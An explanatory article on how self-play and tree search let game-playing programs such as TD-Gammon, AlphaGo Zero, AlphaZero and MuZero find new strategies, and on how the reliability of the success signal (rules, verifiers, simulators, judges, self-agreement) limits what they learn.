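# Self-play and search as sources of new strategies, and their limits without ground truth

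## What self-play, search and ground truth mean

Self-play and search are two ways for an AI system to find moves, programs or proofs that no person has shown it. In self-play, the system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. In search, it tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score best. Both need a signal that separates successful attempts from failed ones. Ground truth is whether an attempt in fact succeeded, regardless of how the system rates it.

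Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show all the parts. Two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, one with crosses and the other with noughts, and the first to get three of their own marks in a line wins. If the grid fills without a line, the game is a draw. The squares here are numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, so the centre is 5 and the corners are 1, 3, 7 and 9.

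### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. For noughts and crosses, it could be a table with one move for each position. Each square is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so the table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 rows. A policy can also involve chance. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, distinguishes a deterministic policy, which returns one action per position, from a stochastic one, which gives every action a probability. Chess and Go have too many positions for a table, so their policies are usually neural networks, which can respond to positions that did not come up in training. In a language model, the position is the text so far and the action is the next word.

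A reward is a number that measures how well the learner did. In noughts and crosses, the obvious choice is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for the moves in between. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy so that it collects more reward. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features of this kind of learning. The learner has to discover good actions by trying them, because nobody tells it which ones are right, and the reward may come long after the action that earned it. In supervised learning, each training example instead pairs a situation with the correct response. A program that learns to copy the moves in recorded games is doing supervised learning, and it gets better at predicting the players' moves, whether or not they played well.

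Noughts and crosses is also the extended example in Sutton and Barto's opening chapter. Their learner plays crosses and keeps a table with its estimate, for every position, of the probability of winning from there. Won positions start at 1. Lost and drawn ones start at 0 (for simplicity, a draw is as bad as a loss), and everything else starts at 0.5. On most turns the learner makes the move that leads to the highest number. Now and then it picks one of the other moves at random, so as to meet positions it might otherwise never see. After each ordinary move it shifts its estimate for the earlier position, $S$, towards its estimate for the later one, $S'$:

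$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \alpha\,[V(S') - V(S)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. Say $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the learner has just won from a position that it valued at 0.5. The new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The next time a game passes through that position, the value of the preceding position rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Credit for the win therefore moves slowly back towards the opening. Only the ones and zeros at the ends of games come from the rules, and every other number in the table is the learner's guess.

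### Self-play and search

This learner still needs an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In noughts and crosses, one copy of the policy plays crosses and another plays noughts.

What the learner learns depends on its opponent, a point Sutton and Barto leave to their readers as an exercise. Suppose crosses opens in corner 1, noughts takes the centre, and crosses takes the opposite corner, 9. If noughts now takes corner 3, it threatens the diagonal 3–5–7, and crosses has to block at 7. But the block gives crosses two open lines, 1–4–7 and 7–8–9, and noughts can close only one of them. The learner could settle on this trap if it played a fixed opponent who always fell for it. If the opponent is a copy that is also learning, the trap stops working,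 because the noughts side loses, lowers its estimates for the corner replies, and sooner or later tries a side square (2, 4, 6 or 8), which holds the draw.

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search outside games, found that "self-play" had no standard definition and that its meaning varied from author to author. In a problem with a single player, for instance, a program may earn its reward by beating the score of its own earlier version. The review calls this self-competition and keeps "self-play" for settings with several players. Work on language models has extended the term to include a model that writes problems for a copy of itself to solve. In this wide sense, self-play is any training in which a system's opponents, partners or problem-setters are copies or earlier versions of itself.

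Search needs no training. In the earlier position, with crosses in 1 and 9 and a nought in the centre, noughts has six empty squares to choose from, and the rest of the game can run in at most 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. A program can follow all of them, score the finished games by the rules and then work backwards, as Plaat describes, assuming that each player always picks their own best move. It finds that the two corner replies lose and the four side replies draw. This takes only the rules and some computing time, with no records of past play. Chess has too many lines to follow to the end, so the program has to stop early and estimate how good each position is, and a bad estimate can make it choose a bad move.

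The simplest kind of search with a language model, called best-of-N, draws several answers to one question and keeps the one that some scorer ranks highest. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, also describe tree searches whose branches are reasoning steps instead of game moves. Search alone doesn't change the policy, but a designer can then train the policy on what the search found, as in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, shogi and Go.

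### What "absent from the training data" can mean

People often say that systems using self-play or search find strategies that were "absent from their training data". That phrase can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. Suppose a program, the imitator, has learned to copy the moves in 10,000 recorded games.

The simplest case is a move that is missing from the records. For example, none of the 10,000 games might open on a side square, while a program trained by self-play opens at 2. To show that this move is new, someone has to check all the records and decide what counts as the same move. Opening at 2 and opening at 6 are the same move on a rotated board, so a single recorded game that opens at 6 would disprove the claim. This check is much harder for a language model, because the same idea can appear in other words or another notation.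 Even if the move is missing from the records, the imitator might still play it, because a neural network can produce moves that it never saw.

A move can also be in the records but so rare that an imitator would almost never make it. Say the position after 1, 5, 9 comes up 1,000 times, and noughts replied on a side square once. A faithful imitator will then play a side square with probability 1/1,000, so in 100 tries it has about a 10% chance of playing one at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Checking whether the move is in the records doesn't help here, because it is. Instead, one has to measure the imitator's probability of playing it before any further training, either by reading it off the network or by drawing a great many samples. With 5,000 tries, the imitator's chance of finding the move at least once is above 99%, so a strategy that looks new after 100 attempts may be one that the imitator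 would have found with more tries.

The corner trap is an example of a new plan made of known moves. The records could contain many corner openings, blocks at 7 and completed lines, but no game in which a player combined them to make two threats at once. Because each move is common, neither looking it up nor checking its probability will show that the plan is new, so we have to compare whole sequences. We also need some evidence that the sequence is a plan and not an accident. The natural test is to change the opponent's replies and see whether the program still plays towards a double threat.

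None of this shows that a move is good. A player that moves at random will produce many unrecorded games, most of them bad. The success signal is used to pick out the good ones.

### Where the signal of success comes from

A verifier is a mechanical check of an answer. A judge is a model or a person that gives a verdict on an answer without being able to check it mechanically. A proxy is a signal that training optimizes in place of the ground truth. In noughts and crosses, a proxy might give one point for every pair of neighbouring crosses, since pairs often come before wins. A learner that maximizes this score will keep making pairs when it should be blocking.

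A success signal is most reliable when it comes from rules that define success. In tic-tac-toe, three crosses in a line is a win because the rules define it as one, so checking the eight possible lines is enough to tell whether crosses has won.

The next kind of ground truth is a mechanical check of something that has a purpose beyond passing the check. To test a program that sorts lists, a verifier can run it on fifty lists and compare the output with the right answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) names programs, proof checkers and reference answers as the usual verifiers in the training of language models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a fixed rule that compares the model's output with a reference answer and returns a number as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends such checks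 wherever a task allows them, because they return the same score every time, cost almost nothing and can't be swayed by flattery. But a check can establish less than its users want. The sorting test leaves all other lists untried, so a program that had merely stored the fifty answers would pass. A correct final number doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. A proof checker is stricter because it covers every step, and the remaining doubt is mostly whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

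A simulator or a learned model of the world is one step further from the facts. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests that an AI system looking for stronger materials could take its reward partly from a simulator that calculates properties such as tensile strength. Even when the calculation is correct, its equations only approximate the real material. A learned model, which is a network trained on data to predict what happens next, adds errors of its own. These tend to be worst in situations unlike the training data, and a new strategy is likely to lead to such situations.

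For many tasks the only signal is a judge's verdict. No program can establish whether an explanation was helpful, so the rating comes from a person or from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict such ratings. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists known faults of language models as judges. They are badly overconfident, their verdicts change with the order of the options, and a single token (a word or a piece of one) can lead them to a wrong verdict. Human judges have a different limitation. Silver and Sutton argue that if an expert scores actions before seeing their consequences, the system can't discover better strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. A judge who had never seen the corner trap might well mark down the move to 9 as a wasted turn.

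The weakest source is agreement among the system's own answers. For example, a model can be given the same maths question forty times and rewarded for its most common answer. The rationale, according to Yang and colleagues, is that sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even by different routes. They also warn that a model with a systematic bias will keep giving the same wrong answer.

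This order is only a rough guide. A good simulator can be more reliable than a sparse set of tests, and an experienced engineer's judgment can be more reliable than a bad simulator.

### Why winning a game counts as ground truth

A program that plays noughts and crosses against itself has access to ground truth, but a model that counts votes among its own answers doesn't. This may seem odd, since neither consults anything outside the computer.

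The philosopher John Searle's *Constitutive Rules* distinguishes regulative rules, which govern behaviour that already exists, as traffic rules govern driving, from constitutive rules, which create the behaviour they govern. Without the rules of noughts and crosses, three crosses in a line would not be a win. When a program applies those rules to the grid in its memory, it determines the result of the actual game rather than estimating the result of a game played elsewhere. Even a closed system, one that receives no new information from outside once training has started, can therefore have ground truth.

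The code could contain a mistake. If the programmer forgot the diagonals, the program will become good at a slightly different game, and its wins will be real but of no use to anybody who plays the usual one. The guarantee also covers only who won a particular game, not the learner's estimates in the middle of a game or how the same policy would do against another opponent.

Whether a drug lowers blood pressure, by contrast, is what Searle calls a brute fact, one that can hold without any institution or rule. A regulator's approval of the drug is an institutional fact, like a win in a game. A programmer can write a simulated patient and test candidate drugs on it a million times, but the results only show what follows from the simulation. If the simulation leaves out a liver enzyme that breaks the drug down, running it more times won't correct the omission. Somebody has to give the drug to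 patients and measure what happens. That measurement is also ground truth, with some error, but it takes months, and nobody can repeat it for a million candidate molecules. A system that searches for drugs therefore has to rely mostly on proxies.

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from measured consequences wherever possible. They contrast an expert who judges a treatment or a cake recipe in advance with a person who reports afterwards how bad the headache is or whether the cake was tasty. The later report is surely the better signal, but a signal from the real world can still be a proxy. They suggest resting heart rate, among other measures, as a reward for a health assistant, but some pills lower it without making the user any fitter.

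## How search and self-play improve a player step by step

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its training as a loop in which a neural network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would on its own, and the network learns to copy the search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same loop in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* for AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

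### The network and the tree search

The network takes a position $s$ and returns a list of move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value, $v$. The entry $p_a$ is the probability of move $a$. The value estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a game without draws, a value of 0.10 means a 55% chance of winning. Before training, the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) are random, so its outputs are meaningless.

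Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Exhaustive search, which can solve noughts and crosses, checks every move because a harmless-looking one may lead to a strong attack. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately skips some moves, but Plaat recalls that it worked much better in Go.

The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position, the root of the tree, and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree and counts its value towards every move on the path from the root (with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves). If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the value instead. Older versions of the method played random moves from the new position to the end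 of the game, which is why it is called "Monte Carlo", but AlphaGo Zero uses $v$.

At each step down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after move $a$ in position $s$, or 0 if there were none. $P(s,a)$ is the move's prior, the probability $p_a$ from the network. $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the move, and the sum under the root adds up the visits to all moves $b$ from that position. The second term is a bonus for exploration, weighted by the constant $c$. It grows slowly while the search visits other moves and shrinks when the search visits the move itself. The search mostly follows the priors early on and the values later.

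AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800. The visit counts at the root then become a new policy, $\pi$:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits, and when $\tau$ is close to 0, the most visited move gets nearly all the probability. AlphaGo Zero used 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to get a variety of positions, and a value close to 0 after that. Visit counts are safer than the averages $Q$ because a move can get a high average from one lucky evaluation, but it gets many visits only if its average stays high.

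### How a neglected move gets its chance

Suppose that $c$ is 1.5 and that only two moves matter. The favoured move has a prior of 0.90, and every visit to it returns a value of 0.10. Its rival has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, so its value starts at 0. After $n$ visits to the favoured move, the scores are

$$0.10 + 1.5 \times 0.90 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n} \quad\text{and}\quad 1.5 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{n}.$$

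After 100 visits, the favoured move scores 0.23 and its rival 0.15. After 179, both score about 0.20, with the rival just ahead, so the search tries the rival on the 180th simulation. If the rival's prior were 0.0001, the search would not try it until about the 460,000th. The bonus grows only with the square root of the visits, so making the prior a hundred times smaller delays the first try by much more than a factor of a hundred.

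If the rival with the 0.01 prior returns a value of 0.40, a 70% chance of winning, its score jumps to about 0.50, against 0.20 for the favoured move. As long as it keeps returning 0.40, it gets every remaining simulation up to the 1,600th. The final counts are 179 for the favoured move and 1,421 for the rival, so the search policy is 0.11 for the favoured move and raises the rival from 0.01 to 0.89. But if the rival's prior is 0.0001, its score after 1,600 simulations is 0.006, against 0.13 for the favoured move. The search therefore never tries the rival, even though it might be just as good.

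A fixed $c$ is a simplification. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, lets $c$ rise slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.33 after 1,600 (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). With MuZero's formula and the same values, the 0.0001 rival would get its first visit after about 116,000 simulations, which is still far too late.

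For this reason AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors at the root during self-play:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a$$

The noise $\eta$ is a list of random numbers that add up to 1, and its weight $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. The numbers come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, so most moves get almost nothing and a few get a large share. If the rival move, whose prior is 0.0001, gets 4% of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.01 and the search first visits it after about 150 simulations. A share of about 0.8% is enough for a visit within 1,600 simulations. On an empty Go board, about 20 of the 362 options (361 points and a pass) get at least that much in a typical draw, and each search draws new noise. The noise changes only the priors, so a bad move visited this way still gets a low value, and the search soon stops visiting it.

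AlphaZero used noise parameters of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, because the noise can be more even when there are fewer legal moves. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used another way to give every move a chance, a bonus that guarantees at least one visit to each move at the root. On an empty Go board, visiting each move once would take 362 of the 1,600 simulations.

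*Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) found that a version of MuZero made better decisions in noughts and crosses after changes that included root noise and deliberate exploration beyond good moves. The result held at the 99% confidence level, but the paper's explanation of how the noise helped is based on examples, without a statistical test.

### What the network learns from each game

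The program plays both sides of a game, choosing every move from the search policy. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game then becomes a training example made up of the position $s$, the search policy $\pi$ and the final result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. AlphaZero also uses 0 for draws. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

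$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared difference between the result and the network's prediction of it. The sum runs over the moves and, for a given $\pi$, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. In the last term, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and $k$ is a constant, set to 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training examples.

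In the example with the two moves, suppose the network valued the position at 0.10 and the player won. The value term is then 0.9² = 0.81. The move term is −0.11 log 0.90 − 0.89 log 0.01, or about 4.11, and nearly all of it comes from the rival move. If the network learned to give the two moves probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89, this term would fall to 0.35. A single training step makes only a small part of that change, since the same weights are used for all other positions. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 700,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, drawn from 4.9 million games.

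The next games use the new weights. The priors are better, so the search spends fewer simulations on bad moves, and the value estimates at the ends of its branches are more accurate. This makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better policy to copy.

### Why the search is a better teacher than the network

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, define an improvement as a new policy that does at least as well as the old one from every position, and better from at least one. A simple way to improve a policy is to shift probability towards moves with higher values. This is certain to work if each value is exactly the expected result of making that move and then following the old policy. In the example, the network's own policy averages about 0.10 from the two moves, and the search policy averages 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.40 ≈ 0.37.

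Looking several moves ahead can help further. Oren and colleagues prove that a player who plans the best play within a limited set of positions, using the old policy's values outside it, does at least as well as one who chooses the best single move and then returns to the old policy. The result also requires exact values and a correct model of the game.

No network has exact values, so the size of the improvement has to be measured. Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, playing its most probable move each turn. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Such a gap could in principle close as the network learns to copy the search, but Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's search remained much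 stronger than its network throughout training, so the network always had more to learn from it.

Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same idea under the name expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is the apprentice. In each round, the network learns to imitate the search, and the search then gets stronger by using the network as a guide. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that a search can plan strong moves for one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, whereas a network can generalize across positions.

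The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A network first learned to imitate a plain tree search, until it won 87 of 162 games against that search. The network then guided the search, which won 97% of games against the plain version. Guidance halved the search's speed, but this mattered much less than the better play it brought, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. Later in training, networks playing without any search comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds.

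What the network is trained to predict also matters. A network trained on the search's whole distribution of visits was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the move the search chose, although both predicted that move about equally well. The visit counts show when two moves are nearly equally good, and choosing the wrong one in those cases does little harm.

Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes moves more probable after wins and less probable after losses. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster. REINFORCE uses a game's result to credit or blame every move in it, including good moves in lost games. The search in expert iteration compares moves within a single position. It also considers several replies to each move, which Anthony and colleagues say keeps its plans from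 being suited only to the current opponent.

### Why an equal opponent helps

A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game, so every position gets the result −1 and no move looks better than any other. If a player wins with probability $q$, the variance of the result is $4q(1-q)$, which is 1 when the players are equal and 0.04 when one of them wins 99% of the time. A program without any knowledge of the game still wins about as often as it loses when it plays against a copy of itself.

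The copy improves at the same pace, so a trick like the corner trap in noughts and crosses soon stops working. In effect, the program gets lessons that become harder as it improves, without anyone having to write them. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of protecting groups of stones from capture.

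Close games between equal opponents don't show that either one plays well. AlphaGo Zero therefore tested each new network in 400 games against the best network so far. The new network had to win more than 55% of them before it could take over generating training games. An equally strong network would pass by luck about 2% of the time. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights, and it still improved. This kind of test covers only play against a closely related network, so it may miss weaknesses that an unusual opponent could expose.

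### What the final result adds

The search policy depends on the network's own values, so the network can't learn from it alone. Suppose the network also learned $v$ from the search's averages, and no real result was used anywhere in the process. If the network valued every position at 0, the search would average zeros and return 0, leaving no error for training to correct.

The final result $z$ breaks this agreement. If the player to move wins 80% of the games from some kind of position and loses the rest, $z$ averages 0.6 there, and the squared error is smallest when $v$ is 0.6. Training on the results therefore moves the network's prediction towards 0.6, whatever it was before. But the results reflect games between the current players, not perfect play. A weak program may lose most of its games from a winning position, and its value for that position will then be too low.

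Even AlphaGo Zero's game results depended partly on its own value estimates. To save computing time, it resigned games that these estimates showed as clearly lost, so an estimate that was wrongly low could cause the defeat that seemed to confirm it. As a check, the program played 10% of its games to the end regardless, and set its threshold for resigning so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games it could have won.

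Results are also scarce, since a game of 200 moves produces 200 search policies but only one winner. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) argues that this can slow value learning, and in turn policy improvement. Anthony and colleagues estimated that they would need more than 100,000 independent games to train a value network without severe overfitting, in which the network memorizes its examples. The expert was too slow to play that many games, so they used games played by the faster apprentice.

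### TD-Gammon and MuZero

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, improved through self-play with much less search. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a network that estimates the result of a position but gives no move probabilities. In training, the program scored the position after every legal move and made the move with the best score. It learned by bringing each estimate closer to the next one in the same game:

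$$w_{t+1}-w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

$w$ stands for the network's weights, $t$ counts the positions in the game, and $Y_t$ is the estimate for position $t$. As before, $\alpha$ sets the learning speed. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ shows how to change the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a surprise also corrects the estimates for earlier positions. With $\lambda$ at 0, only the latest estimate changes, as in Sutton and Barto's rule for noughts and crosses. With $\lambda$ at 1, the corrections for any position $k$ add up to about $z - Y_k$, the difference between the result and the estimate, so the network in effect learns from the final result, as AlphaZero's does.

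At the end of the game, the result $z$ replaces the next estimate, so TD-Gammon also learns from an outcome determined by the rules. With a smaller $\lambda$, however, the result affects the estimates for opening positions only slowly, as it did in noughts and crosses.

Deep search was infeasible at the time because backgammon has 21 different dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. Version 2.0 looked two half-moves ahead when it played, and Tesauro expected that searching one half-move deeper would remove many of its endgame errors. During training, the only improvement over the network's own evaluations came from picking the best available move, and search didn't supply a policy for the network to copy. That was enough for a network with 40 hidden units, trained on 200,000 games, to match Tesauro's earlier program,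 which had learned from expert games. Later versions, which also used hand-designed features of the board, came close to the best human players.

MuZero keeps the deep search but has to learn a model of the game it searches. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the legal moves, the position after each move and the end of the game. In MuZero, one part of the network turns the board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third gives the usual move probabilities and value. Training only requires the predictions to be accurate over five moves, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board.

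MuZero still plays its moves in the real game, where the actual rules, not the learned model, determine who wins. In Go, chess and shogi, it learns its values from the final result. For Atari video games, which can last half an hour, Schrittwieser and colleagues set the target as the points scored over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what would come after them. This target is partly observed and partly estimated, as in TD-Gammon.

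MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, MuZero played as well when it searched with its own model for ten seconds, a hundred times as long as in training, as AlphaZero did with the actual rules. In the Atari games, the benefit of more search levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

### Where the loop breaks

Suppose the search in the two-move example stops after 100 simulations. The favoured move has all the visits, so the search policy gives it a probability of 1 and the other move 0. Training the network on this policy lowers its prior for the other move even further, although no simulation has tried that move, and the next search will take even longer to reach it.

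Root noise helps only with moves from the current position. If a plan depends on an unlikely reply four moves later, the search may overlook that reply until a game reaches that position, which may seldom happen. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks consistent when the program plays itself. In backgammon the dice keep producing new positions, so TD-Gammon didn't need added noise.

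A small number of simulations makes the problem worse. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), AlphaZero's search doesn't guarantee an improvement in that case, but a variant called Gumbel AlphaZero does. It randomly picks a set of different candidate moves, guided by the network's probabilities, divides the simulations among them, and drops the weaker candidates round by round until one is left. The network learns from estimated values instead of visit counts, and the value network supplies estimates for moves that the search didn't try. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this kind of guarantee as unusual among versions of Monte Carlo tree search. However, *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that the value network's estimates can put a lot of probability on untried moves, which may be disastrous when a single mistake loses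 the game. It proposes training the network on all moves but playing only those that the search has visited.

Errors in the network's value estimates can make the search favor a worse move. If the rival move's true value is −0.20 but the network estimates it at 0.40, the search will still put 89% of its probability on that move. The average result then falls from about 0.10 to −0.17, and the network learns to copy the mistake. More simulations can expose the error, but only if the network evaluates later positions more accurately.

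A player can choose good moves even when its estimates are wrong. TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point, and the best moves often differ by less than that. But the positions it had to choose between looked much alike, so it made nearly the same error for all of them and still ranked them correctly. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that averaging the estimates in a search also helps. If 100 positions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors of typically 0.2, the average will be off by about 0.02, whereas a search that picks the highest estimate will typically find one of about 0.5. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the positions share.

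Oren and colleagues propose giving less weight to uncertain value estimates. Their method multiplies each move's estimated advantage by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the estimate and $\tau^2$ is the expected variance among true advantages ($\tau$ here is not the temperature). If the two variances are equal, the method halves the estimated advantage. It improved overall performance in tests that included chess and small-board (9×9) Go.

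The loop also needs games that end in a usable result. Two random players can repeat the same moves forever in some games, and Tesauro noted that a network would then never receive a reward. Backgammon mostly avoids this because pieces move only forwards unless the opponent hits them. AlphaZero cut off very long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws. That gives every game a result, but if every game were a draw, every position would have the same $z$ and the values could not distinguish good play from bad.

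MuZero's average score across 57 Atari games was about 50 times the human level, but it scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. Random play also scored 0, while the human testers averaged 4,753.

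## Strategies found by self-play that people had not used

A claim that self-play found a new strategy needs evidence that people had not been playing it and that it works, because a move can surprise every expert and still be bad. For several of the best-known examples, the evidence for one of these points is much stronger than for the other.

### TD-Gammon's opening moves

In backgammon, each player moves fifteen checkers along a track of 24 points, numbered from 24 down to 1. An opponent who lands on a lone checker hits it and sends it back to the start. For about thirty years, nearly every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to move a checker from point 6 to point 5. This play, called slotting, left the checker exposed, but if the opponent missed it, the player could quickly build a strong block. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting, which uses the 1 to move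 one of the two rearmost checkers from 24 to 23.

Tesauro traces the change in expert play to a 1992 magazine article by Bill Robertie, a former world champion, which included a rollout by TD-Gammon. In a rollout, a program plays each candidate position to the end several thousand times with different dice rolls, then compares the average results. Splitting had the better average. A few leading players tried it in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

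The rules determine the score of every game in a rollout, but TD-Gammon chose the moves for both sides. If it played badly after a slot, slotting would look worse than it is. Tesauro considers this a minor problem in practice, because even rollouts by intermediate programs had proved reliable for most ordinary moves, though less so for decisions about doubling the stakes. The tournaments were a separate test because people chose the moves, though a handful of good results could be luck. Splitting is a simple move that any expert could have considered, and TD-Gammon contributed a better estimate of its value. It didn't have to be the stronger player to do this. Robertie estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class opponents.

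In the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He hit a checker with part of the roll and used the rest to move two checkers from point 11 to point 7. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would instead have used the rest to move two checkers from point 21 to point 17, giving up what experts considered the better defensive point. The evidence that this play is better comes almost entirely from TD-Gammon's rollout, which put it ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. Many experts raised their opinion of point 17 as a result.

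### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results in AI research, quotes DeepMind's David Silver as saying that Go players learn to use this move only on the third or fourth line. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first thought move 37 was a mistake.

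Google, which owns DeepMind, announced after the match that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. The announcement doesn't explain the calculation. AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves, and the figure is presumably the probability that this network gave to move 37. If so, it estimates how rare the move is in human play and doesn't measure how good the move was. The estimate is also unreliable, because a network has few examples of rare moves to learn from.

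Even if the one-in-10,000 figure is exact, a person could still think of the move. In a million positions that each offered one such move, people would play about 100 of them. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

According to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's page on the program's history, AlphaGo first studied thousands of expert games and then played against versions of itself. A program that only imitated experts would almost never have played move 37, so the move came from self-play and search.

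AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place, but a single win doesn't show whether one particular move was good. Better evidence comes from KataGo, a later and stronger program that also trained by self-play. In AI Sensei's analysis, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo's evaluation didn't depend on AlphaGo's choice, although the two programs learned by similar methods and might make the same mistakes.

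### AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences

Go players study joseki, corner sequences that experts have refined over centuries and regard as fair to both sides. AlphaGo Zero began with random play and no human games, so it rediscovered any joseki it played. Silver and colleagues recorded when five common joseki first appeared in its training games, counting rotated and reflected versions as the same.

Silver and colleagues also tracked which corner sequence the program played most often at each stage of training. After 10 hours it favored a weak sequence. After 47 hours it favored the 3-3 invasion, also common in professional play, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from both edges. Later it switched to a variation that they describe as previously unknown. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver says that the program dropped some human joseki (standard corner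 sequences), such as one with a knight's-move pincer, and that professionals now study its replacements.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from humans. Human beginners learn early about ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

The claim that people had not played the new variations rests on expert knowledge. Fan Hui, a former European champion, co-wrote the paper, but it describes no search through game records. The evidence that the program played well is far stronger. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Each player had two hours, and the new program ran on 4 of Google's specialized chips while its opponent ran on 48.

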